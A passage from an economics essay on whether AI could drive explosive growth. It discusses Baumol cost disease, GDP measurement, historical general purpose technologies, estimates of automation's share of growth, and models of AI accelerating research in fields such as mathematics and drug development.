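The two kinds of limit also differ when substitution is easy. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, points out that a high σ between consumer goods can raise growth only to the fast sector's rate, 20% in the example. But a σ above 1 in production, between labour and what he calls information capital (computers, software and the like), can make growth accelerate without limit, because this capital helps produce more of itself. In his simulation with σ = 1.25 and capital productivity rising 10% a year, growth explodes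 after about 70 years.

### The size of the effect so far

US data show a small Baumol effect. Nordhaus compared price changes with spending changes for 89 categories of consumption between 1929 and 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as expected if σ is below 1. This shift slowed the growth of total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But six categories built on information technology, such as telephone and internet services, gained share as a group while their prices fell. *Structural Change within the Services Sector, Baumol's Cost Disease* (Şen, 2020) also finds only minor declines in productivity growth, and concludes that the effect matters less as economies develop.

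That record is weak reassurance about AI, because the drag depends on how unevenly sectors progress. In the two-sector model, growth slows each year by

s × (1 − s) × (1 − σ) × (gap between the sectors' productivity growth rates)²,

where s is the fast sector's share of spending. With a gap of 19 points, growth initially falls by about 0.45 points a year. With a gap of 2 points it falls by 0.005. If AI transformed some industries and left others alone, the gap could be much wider than anything in Nordhaus's data.

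### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus also proposed six signs that an economy is heading for a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) revisits them with newer data. It keeps three of the six and adds others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12.

| Sign | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford, July 2026 |
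|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, hard to track |
| Productivity growth is rising | No | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but 80% only around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | Dropped, could point either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital is rising | Yes, but over a century away | Mild to strong on three measures |
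| Official statistics are missing rapid growth | No | Dropped, for lack of regular data |

In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passed 20% when the capital share reached 80%. Overall, the Stanford team sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. It rates six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence.

Both indicators rated as strong evidence are continuing old trends. The tracker compares each indicator with what its behaviour before 2020 would predict if its trend had gone flat in 2010, so a share that keeps rising at its old pace can eventually count as strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to change in any explosion, has stayed within its past range.

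### How GDP adds up unlike goods

Software and care have no common unit, so statisticians weight them by price, and measured growth depends heavily on which year's prices they use. Over the 30 years of the example, software output rises 33-fold and care output 2.5-fold. At the first year's prices, a unit of software counts as much as a unit of care, so total output rises 17.9-fold. At the last year's prices, it rises only 2.7-fold. The United States uses a chained index, which compares each year with the next using both years' prices and multiplies the annual changes together. By that measure, total output rises about 4.7-fold.

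Counting units also misses changes in quality, such as when this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as fast. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) describes the usual remedy, hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates how its price has changed with those characteristics held constant.

Adjusting for quality greatly raises the measured growth of AI production. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that US spending on AI computing rose 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, and that the price of AI output of a given quality fell about 94% a year. Adjusted for quality, AI production grew more than 2,000% a year.

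Little of this shows up in GDP, partly because AI is mostly an input to other products. When a bank uses AI to answer customers, GDP counts the bank's services, so the AI affects GDP only if those services improve or get cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added 4 percentage points to US growth in 2025 if they had all passed straight into final goods. They call this an upper bound and don't think mismeasurement of AI changes the headline figures much yet. Their quality adjustment also relies on benchmark scores, which are only a rough guide to usefulness.

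New goods can make GDP a poor guide to welfare, even when the statistics are perfect. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines an economy that produces only food, which grows 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose output grows 1% a year. People get as much food as they would have had without the invention, plus music, so they are better off. But as they tire of extra food, they spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall further, leaving it lower than if nobody had ever invented them.

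Chained GDP avoids such oddities only if everyone divides their spending in the same way and would keep the same proportions as they got richer if prices stayed the same. Real people don't spend this way. Trammell points out that readers spend their money on new books, even though anyone can already open unlimited free copies of the *Canterbury Tales*.

### Slow growth and high living standards

Coey (2025) argues that the Baumol effect is a poor guide to how far AI will change people's lives. In his example, people want houses and computer code in equal amounts, and only coding gets more productive. Workers gradually move into building until nearly all of them work there, and growth falls to zero. Measured growth would be zero both in a stagnant economy today and in one where code is almost free, yet life in them could be very different.

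The size of the difference depends on σ, as the earlier ceilings on output did. If people start by spending half their money on each good and builders never become more productive, unlimited progress in coding eventually makes people 4 times as well off at σ = 0.5 and 1,024 times as well off at σ = 0.9. Growth falls to zero in both cases, so Coey is right that we can't tell from the final growth rate which of these economies we would be living in.

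Coey's simplest example is the σ = 0 case, where even infinitely productive programmers only double living standards. Larger gains would also appear in chained GDP, as a period of fast growth before the slowdown. Coey acknowledges in a footnote that cumulative GDP growth can track living standards when spending patterns don't depend on income. His argument is strongest where tastes change with income or statisticians miss quality improvements. He would rather ask which sectors AI will improve, by how much, and how much those sectors matter to people.

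### Models with a single consumption good

Many models of explosive growth, including Epoch AI's GATE, cannot produce a Baumol effect because they contain only one consumption good. When AI raises output in these models, there is no good with slower productivity growth for spending to move to. Critics say this leaves out the main obstacle to explosive growth, since no earlier wave of automation, from farm machinery to computers, raised productivity equally for every product.

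However, explosive growth requires fast progress only in whatever people spend most of their money on. If robots raised productivity growth in home care from 1% to 10% in year 30 of the example, total growth would jump from 2.3% to 10.7%. For total growth to reach 30%, productivity in care would have to grow by about 31% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the Baumol effect as the reason some growth economists emphasise full automation.

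New products could weaken the Baumol effect by replacing those whose output rises slowly. Baumol noted that radio and recordings had become close substitutes for live performance, which let an hour of a musician's work reach many more listeners. As care became more expensive relative to everything else, companies would have more incentive to invent substitutes for it. But Trammell's quartets show that new products can also renew the effect and slow measured growth, if people want them and their output rises slowly.

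### Services that people want from people

Some services may not be automated, however capable machines become, because customers want a human to provide them. Coey calls this demand for authenticity, and by definition technology cannot meet it. Today's spending on human services is a poor guide to the size of this demand, because some of that spending is for benefits machines might also provide. For example, parents want small classes partly because each child gets more attention, which an AI tutor might provide. But someone who wants to confess to a priest probably wants a human to hear the confession.

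Even a small demand for services that only humans can provide could slow growth. Suppose people initially spend 10% of their money on these services, their supply is fixed, and the supply of everything else grows 30% a year. At σ = 0.5, the services take half of all spending after about 8 years, and overall growth falls from 27% to 15% a year. After 17 years, they take 90% of spending and growth is down to 3%, although output has risen ninefold. At σ = 0.9, the services would take 75 years to reach half of spending. Workers displaced by machines could also delay the slowdown by moving into these services. If the share of workers employed there rose from a tenth to all of them, the slowdown would come about nine years later.

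Trammell gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply will permanently limit GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural beaches, historical artefacts and "the human touch". He puts the chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate at about one half, since it could also stay low for other reasons even after full automation. He adds that if governments banned people from selling their labour or renting out beaches, they could remove some of these limits and measured growth would explode, but people would be worse off.

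## What electricity, computers and earlier growth episodes show

Other inputs have become cheap before. Between 1830 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam in a Lancashire textile mill fell by 80%. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and there was no lasting rise in that rate when electricity, engines or computers arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) presents this record alongside Jones's other arguments for expecting AI to add only modestly to growth over the next decade or two.

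At 2% a year, income per person rises nearly 20-fold in 150 years, so the inventions clearly mattered, but the steady rate doesn't show how. Perhaps each one was too small a part of the economy to change its growth rate. Or perhaps, as Jones suggested to the Stanford alumni, growth would have slowed without a supply of great new ideas, and each invention kept it going a while longer. If so, US growth could stay at 2% even if AI is the most important invention of the century.

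### What each technology added

Economists call steam, electricity and computing general purpose technologies, because they keep improving and find uses in most industries. To estimate how much one of them adds to annual growth, economists sum two parts:

1. the growth of the new equipment, multiplied by the share of national income it earns;
2. the growth of TFP in making that equipment, multiplied by its makers' share of output.

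In the late 1990s, for example, the US stock of computer hardware grew 36% a year but earned only 1.8% of income, so the first part, the product of the two, was 0.65 percentage points.

| Technology | Period | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
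| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, US | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, US | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| Computers, software and telecoms, US | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts compiled all of these figures, those for steam and computers in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) and those for electricity in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). Unlike the others, the electricity figures include knock-on gains in the factories that used electricity. Adjusting prices for quality raises the computer figures by a little under 0.2 points relative to those for the older technologies.

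None of the figures subtracts what the same money would have earned in older equipment, so they can overstate a technology's importance. Crafts cites an estimate that if James Watt had never improved the steam engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Most users still found water power cheaper.

### Steam and the wait for better engines

Watt patented his engine in 1769, but by 1830 steam supplied only as much power as water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. Steam spread slowly because the early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. Work that took 12.5 pounds of coal with Watt's design took 5 pounds with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used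 almost none.

*Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) dates steam's peak effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Railways accounted for 0.26 of the 0.38 points at that peak.

AI is getting cheaper much faster than steam did. At the 38.5% annual decline that Bontadini and colleagues estimated, its price would fall by 80% in less than three and a half years, a drop that took steam 80 years. So a century-long wait for the technology itself to improve seems unlikely this time. But electrification was delayed in the factories that bought the power, and that kind of delay is harder to rule out for AI.

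### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, so managers had to put machines where the shaft could power them. Electric motors began to drive factory machinery in the early 1880s, but they still supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories in 1900, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

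Many factories that switched to electricity first replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, which changed production little. The bigger gain came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, because machines could then be placed in whatever order suited the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this shift between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that electricity's main benefit was greater output from the same capital and labour, and that saving energy mattered less.

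David and Wright (1999), in *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution*, describe a "productivity pause" of about three decades, during which TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year, compared with more than 5% in the 1920s. Productivity growth rose most in the industries that adopted unit drive most widely, and Crafts uses that pattern to attribute 2.4 points of manufacturing's annual growth in the 1920s to unit drive. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so this added about 0.7 points to national growth. Electricity's other effects added only about 0.3 points a year, even in its best decade. The estimate for unit drive would also include the effect of anything else that helped the same industries in those years, so 0.7 may be too high.

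Cheap power was the smaller part of the gain from electrification. The scarce inputs were factories designed around electric power and people who knew how to lay them out and run them. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) argues that every general purpose technology needs new plant, skills, regulations and ways of organising work, which typically take decades to put in place. Owners also had little reason to scrap a steam-powered factory that still worked.

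### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David reports estimates that US TFP growth fell from about 1.4% a year between 1929 and 1966 to almost zero between 1966 and 1989. He thought the economy was partway through a slow changeover like electrification, and that productivity growth could well recover once firms had reorganised.

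Crafts thinks economists had expected too much from computers too soon. Between 1974 and 1990, computers, software and telecoms equipment earned only 3.3% of income, but they contributed 0.68 percentage points of the 1.36% annual growth in output per hour, or half. These technologies were already raising measured productivity, while everything else was contributing less to growth than before.

Growth in output per hour recovered to 2.43% a year from 1996 to 2001, 1.07 points faster than in 1974–1990. Computing's contribution rose by 1.11 points between those periods, enough to account for the whole increase. The faster growth ended around 2005, although chips kept improving. An extra point a year for ten years leaves output about 10% higher than it would have been, so an enormous fall in the price of computing produced something close to a one-time rise in the level of output rather than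 a lasting rise in its growth rate.

The human part of the work remained scarce. Jones gives the example of inverting a matrix, a standard calculation in statistics and engineering. A computer does it almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

The slump in growth between 1966 and 1989 gives some support to the idea that new technologies mostly keep growth from slowing. It came after electrification was largely complete and while computing was still a small part of the economy. But oil prices also rose steeply in the 1970s, and a single slump is weak evidence.

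### How much of US growth came from automation

Studies of one technology at a time can't show how much automation as a whole contributed. Jones and Tonetti try to measure the total with official data on US private business from 1950 to 2023. They also use data on farming since 1950 and on four other industries from 1987 to 2017. The numbers here come from version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026, which they call preliminary.

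In their task model, TFP growth has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of income × (growth of machines' task productivity − growth of labour's task productivity).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any improvement that helps all tasks equally. Official data give TFP growth and machines' share of income. For private business, Jones and Tonetti work out the rest as follows:

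1. Output per worker, after an adjustment for labour's share of income, grew 2.3% a year.
2. Automation itself explains some of that, because it concentrates the same workforce on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, automating 1% of the tasks people still do raises the measure in step 1 by 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43%.
3. Machines took over 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year, which explains 2.4 points. The baseline is what is left, about −0.1%.
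4. TFP grew 1.2% a year, so the second part of the formula must supply 1.3 points. Machines earned 35% of income on average, and dividing 1.3 by 0.35 gives a gap of about 3.7 points, or 3.6 before rounding.

Machines therefore improved at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Across individual industries, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in farming to 9.5 in computer manufacturing.

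Step 2 depends on which tasks firms automate first. Jones and Tonetti assume that, on average, these tasks cost more in labour than other tasks. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, since people are slow, and therefore expensive, at things like long calculations that machines do easily. If firms had mostly automated tasks that people did cheaply, each step of automation would have freed fewer workers, so the baseline would be higher and the gap smaller.

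Step 3 requires the automated share of tasks in each decade, which no official source records. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each sector, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed at the start of the period. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

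The result is very sensitive to the language model's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, the automated share would have reached about 64% in 2023 instead of 81%, and the gap between machines and people would be 0.1 points instead of 3.6. It is hard to be confident that a language model can distinguish between those two shares for an entire economy. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

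### Why better machines on the same tasks add little

Jones and Tonetti calculate that private business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even with machines still improving at their actual pace on the tasks they already did.

The loss is so large because the tasks are complements, which makes machines' share of income shrink as they improve. The table shows how quickly their share shrinks if machines start with 35% of income and improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. σ stays at 0.3, and the quantities of machines and labour are fixed.

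| Years after automation stops | Machines' share of income | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.68 |
| 20 | 9% | 0.33 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.15 |

The formula that gave 19% for cognitive labour implies that even infinitely productive machines would have raised output by only about 20% in this example. Actual TFP rose about 2.4-fold between 1950 and 2023. In the model, most of the difference comes from machines taking on new tasks and then improving at those too.

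Switching from a worker to a machine adds nothing to TFP at first, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes over the following years, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Automation's share of growth is therefore zero if only the switch is counted, but 87% if the later improvement on newly automated tasks is counted. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts the share at "around half".

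The 87% loss also depends on σ. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, which means TFP in the frozen economy would have fallen. In an earlier version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti reported a loss of essentially all TFP growth. A critique from July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), gives the paper's σ as 0.2, which would put the loss between 57% and 87%. All of these losses are large, but they rely on the same ChatGPT estimates of automation.

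If the accounting is roughly right, AI's effect on growth will depend more on how quickly it starts doing work that people still do than on how good it gets at coding and writing.

### When growth did speed up

Growth looks steady at 2% a year only if the record starts in 1870. Crafts's figures imply that British output per person grew about 0.2% a year between 1760 and 1800, 0.5% between 1800 and 1830, and 1.1% between 1830 and 1860. The growth rate rose about fivefold, but this took most of a century.

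Steam can't explain the early part of this rise, because it added almost nothing before 1830. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", with rapid productivity growth coming later. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, similarly distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from new methods of invention, which have long-lasting effects. The IMF (2025) puts AI in both categories, as a general purpose technology and a method of invention. If that is right, the Industrial Revolution may be a better precedent for AI than the electric motor.

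Michael Kremer, whose O-ring model dates from the same year, looked much further back in a 1993 paper on world population since one million BC. He assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everyone else can use the invention. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas. His argument has four steps:

1. Output is A × N^α, where A is the level of technology and N is population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed.
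2. For most of history, population grew whenever there was food to spare, until income per person was back at subsistence. Income per person is A × N^(α−1), and for this to stay constant, population must grow 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.
3. Technology grows at a rate of g × N, where g is each person's contribution.
4. Population therefore grows at a rate of g × N/(1 − α), which is proportional to population itself.

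This is faster than exponential growth. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250, so population would become infinite after 2,000 years. That can't happen, but the population estimates Kremer collected follow the pattern fairly well until about 1970.

| Period | World population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
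| 1500–1800 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.6 billion | 0.9% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, which had started with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania.

A handful of regions is a tiny sample, and the early population figures are close to guesses. The model also doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain when China had far more people. But these objections don't cast doubt on the broad rise in growth. Between 1500 and 1800 incomes barely rose, so world output can't have grown much faster than population, perhaps 0.3% a year. It now grows about 3% a year. Explosive growth would mean another tenfold rise in the growth rate, and the last one took roughly two centuries.

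Kremer's loop depended on extra output leading to more people. From the nineteenth century onwards, families in richer countries had fewer children, and higher output raised incomes instead of population. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. People still had new ideas, and more of them worked in research, but greater wealth no longer automatically made the population grow faster. AI could in principle restore the loop, because a richer economy can buy more chips even if its people have fewer children.

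### How fast whole economies have grown

East Asia provides the best evidence on how fast a large economy can expand for decades. By official figures, China's output grew about 10% a year between 1980 and 2010. A 1995 study by the economist Alwyn Young found that South Korea's output outside farming grew at a similar rate between 1966 and 1990, while its capital stock grew almost 14% a year, doubling about every five years. Total factor productivity contributed only 1.7 percentage points a year to that output growth, and the rest came from more machines and more, better-educated workers.

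Knowledge became cheap for these countries because they could copy production methods that richer countries had spent a century inventing. They still lacked factories, roads and trained workers, and they built these up by saving a large share of their income and moving people out of farming. Growth slowed as the supply of new workers shrank and there was less left to copy.

This makes East Asia a partial test of what abundant thinking can do while machines and skilled people are still scarce. The result was growth of about 10% a year, far above 2% but only a third of the 30% that counts as explosive. The comparison may understate what AI could do, since South Korea couldn't manufacture more workers when it ran short of them. But in another way it overstates this, because South Korea could import equipment and sell its products to much larger economies, and the world as a whole can't. The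 rare cases of growth above 30% have also relied on the rest of the world. Guyana has grown that fast in several years since 2020, but only because foreign companies began pumping its offshore oil.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Steam engines and electric motors replaced muscle, and computers replaced calculation and filing, while people went on doing the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over nearly half of all tasks in US private business between 1950 and 2023, but growth didn't accelerate. If those estimates are roughly right, automation can take over a large share of tasks without raising growth above 2%.

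That is weaker evidence about a technology that could do nearly everything else too. Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke with the historical trend about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. Bayesian Investor also expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever tasks growth requires, including physical ones. The claim about a break with the trend seems right, since earlier machines such as the steam engine could not learn new kinds of work. The 2030 date is much more doubtful, because it depends on rapid progress on cognitive tasks carrying over to robots.

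Jones relies on the 2% record more than most, but he still calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, though he expects the remaining human tasks to delay this. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argues that the right precedent depends on how much human labour AI replaces. General purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually and unevenly. But if AI replaces human labour in most domains, the closest precedents would be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming.

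Adjustment has become quicker with each technology. Steam took about a century to reach its peak effect, and electricity gave its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. The boost from computing came in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Three cases are too few to extrapolate from, and the start dates are somewhat arbitrary. Still, most firms already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI for cognitive work, whereas in 1900 a factory owner had to rebuild to get the full benefit of electric motors. Firms that want robots to do physical work may need changes closer to the factory owner's rebuilding.

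## How far cheap thinking speeds up research

Reorganising a factory or an office raises output once. Research can do more, because everyone can use a new idea at the same time, and the rate of new ideas largely determines how fast productivity grows. If AI sped up research, growth would be faster for as long as new ideas kept coming at the higher rate.

The speedup might not last long. Suppose technology and research effort both grow 2% a year, and every doubling of technology doubles the effort needed for the next 1% improvement. If AI then makes all research 2.25 times as productive, technology growth jumps to 4.5% a year. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls to 2.8% after 35 years and eventually returns to 2%. Technology ends up 2.25 times as advanced as it would have been without AI. If every doubling instead made the next improvement eight times as hard, technology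 would end up only 31% more advanced.

A single jump in research productivity therefore raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, and the full gain can take decades to arrive. Growth stays higher only if ideas stop getting harder to find or if AI keeps making research more productive.

Economists disagree about how much harder it is getting to find new ideas. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from a US think tank, describes two conflicting findings. In the first, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, an increase of about 7% a year. They found similar patterns in other industries.

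Teresa Fort and colleagues studied four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and that ideas still help firms grow about as much. Something else has slowed the growth of all firms alike. EIG suggests possible causes including the slower spread of ideas from leading firms, slower growth in the number of workers, and lobbying by large companies. Both findings could be partly right, because patents are a rough count of ideas and one may cover a much smaller advance than another. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI would run out of easy ideas more slowly, but its ideas would still have to spread through an economy that is slow to take them up.

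### What a research team gains from AI

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, works out how much AI could speed up a research team with a fixed budget. (He is not the Jones of Jones and Tonetti.) The team has to perform many tasks, and a CES function combines them:

rate of progress = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

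Z is whatever the team wants to improve, such as a firm's productivity or patients' survival. The output of each task is r, and ζ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in Z is harder than the last. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and σ.

In the main example, σ is 0.5, and machines do half of the tasks for a third of the budget. "Machines" here covers microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers. The one-third figure comes from official statistics, in which about two thirds of research spending pays for staff. If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress would speed up 2.25 times:

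1. With the same researchers as before, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ⅓), or 1.5. This is the same calculation that gave 1.5 for infinitely productive cognitive labour.
2. The team no longer has to pay for machine tasks. It spends that third of the budget on people and hires 1.5 times as many.
3. Since people are now the only scarce input, 1.5 times as many of them produce 1.5 times as much, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

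The same reasoning covers any mix of tasks. If AI becomes infinitely productive at some of them, and the rest account for a share u of today's research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1/u)^(1/(1−σ)).

| Tasks with infinite productivity | Spending on other tasks, u | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of current machine tasks | 83% | 1.3 | 1.44 | 2.1 |
| All current machine tasks | 67% | 1.8 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
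| All machine tasks and 25% of human tasks | 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 48 | 225 | 50,625 |
| Half of machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 23% | 8 | 18 | 337 |
| Half of machine tasks and all human tasks | 17% | 13 | 36 | 1,296 |

Benjamin Jones reports the 1.44, 2.25, 4 and 225 in the σ = 0.5 column, and the other figures follow from the formula. The 1.44 reflects a limit on AI, which can't replace a centrifuge or a building however clever it is. The same limit applies to the 225-fold speed-up, which requires infinitely productive telescopes and laboratories as well as infinitely productive thinking. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the speed-up is 18.

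The number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Jones sets a tenfold speed-up as the test for transformative AI, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth by about that much. At σ = 0.5, AI can't achieve this speed-up, however intelligent it is, until it has taken over about half of the tasks human researchers now do. If it takes over 60% of human tasks, machines would have to be about 100 times as productive as they are today, and if it takes over 80%, about ten times. If half of the machine tasks can't improve, AI has to take over at least 78% of human tasks.

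Automation also does little by itself if the machines are mediocre. In the example, a machine does a task for a quarter of what a person would cost. Extending such machines to every research task would again speed up progress by a factor of 2.25.

All these figures are too high for a sudden change, because Jones assumes that hiring more researchers doesn't raise their wages. That is reasonable for one laboratory. But if every laboratory tried to hire 1.5 times as many people, there wouldn't be enough researchers, and the 2.25-fold gain would be closer to 1.5-fold until universities had trained more.

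### How strong the bottlenecks are

The results in the table depend heavily on σ. Jones's best evidence for a σ of 0.5 is his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covers hundreds of scientific and technological fields and estimates how far one team member's strength makes up for another's weakness. The estimated σ was below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. Unlike the manufacturing estimates, this is direct evidence about research. But it measures how people combine with one another, and a machine that does some of the tasks might combine with people differently.

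Jones adds two thought experiments. If one mistake can ruin a whole project, as it can in rocket design, σ is at most 1. And if people have already become vastly better at some important research task without progress exploding, σ is probably low. His examples of such tasks are regression analysis in economics and observation with telescopes and microscopes, which improve on the naked eye almost without limit.

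The second argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a task took 1% of the research budget before computers made it a million times cheaper. Even at σ = 1, where there is no ceiling, progress would speed up by only 15%. So we can learn about σ from the lack of an explosion only if the improved task used to take a large part of researchers' time. Regression on today's scale never took up their time, because nobody attempted it by hand.

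Particle physics may be a better case. In her discussion of Jones's paper, Bronwyn Hall notes that computing transformed key tasks in the field, yet people still do a large share of the important work. New instruments create new tasks for researchers, such as deciding what to look for in large amounts of data. If AI does the same, the share of research tasks done by people will shrink more slowly than a fixed list of today's tasks would suggest.

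### Bottlenecks between fields

A tenfold speed-up in one field may do little for the economy because of what Jones calls the "double bottleneck". Slow tasks hold back each field, and the fields where progress stays slow hold back overall growth through the Baumol effect.

Suppose productivity grows 1.8% a year everywhere, until AI makes research ten times faster in the fields that serve half of the economy and productivity growth there rises to 18%. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two halves is 0.5, overall growth first rises to 9.9%, but spending then shifts towards the half that AI didn't help. Growth falls to 4.8% after 20 years and 2.6% after 40. This assumes researchers stay in their fields. As the neglected half became relatively expensive, improving it would become more profitable, and AI could make it easier for researchers to move there.

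If growth came from new ideas alone, productivity research would have to run about 17 times faster than it does now, in nearly every field that matters, to produce growth of 30% a year. Much smaller gains would still be valuable. A 1.44-fold speed-up would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year. If that somehow lasted 150 years, living standards would rise 47-fold instead of 15-fold.

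### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so AI should face fewer bottlenecks there than almost anywhere else. Results in 2026 fit that expectation. By August, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many failed attempts it had paid for.

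In its next release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) adds that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. If the success rate was the same for the ten problems in August, and failures cost as much as successes, each solution cost about $22,000 with failures included. That is still far less than a year of a mathematician's salary. But the two sets of problems were different, and the success rate on the harder ones may have been lower.

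Once proofs are this easy to produce, checking them becomes a larger part of the work. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper's construction. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, one person would need about 14 years to check the October release.

But mathematics also has a good way round that bottleneck. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step. OpenAI's August release included proofs in Lean. Few other fields have a comparable way to check results, which is one reason not to take mathematics as a guide to the rest of science.

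People would still be needed, mostly to choose worthwhile problems and understand the answers. If those tasks account for 1% of today's spending on mathematics, research in the field could speed up at most 10,000-fold at σ = 0.5. Very little of that speed-up would raise GDP directly. A faster algorithm can save money as soon as it is published, but most theorems have no immediate use, and when a machine relies on a proof, someone still has to build the machine.

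### Drugs and laboratory science

Drug development is close to the opposite case. To design a cancer drug, researchers may have to find the mutation that drives the tumour, work out the structure and function of the protein involved, and find a compound that blocks it without serious side effects. Then they have to test the compound in cells, animals and people. Jones gives AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as an example of how little improving one step can do. It made huge gains on an important task, but they don't by themselves speed up drug design very much.

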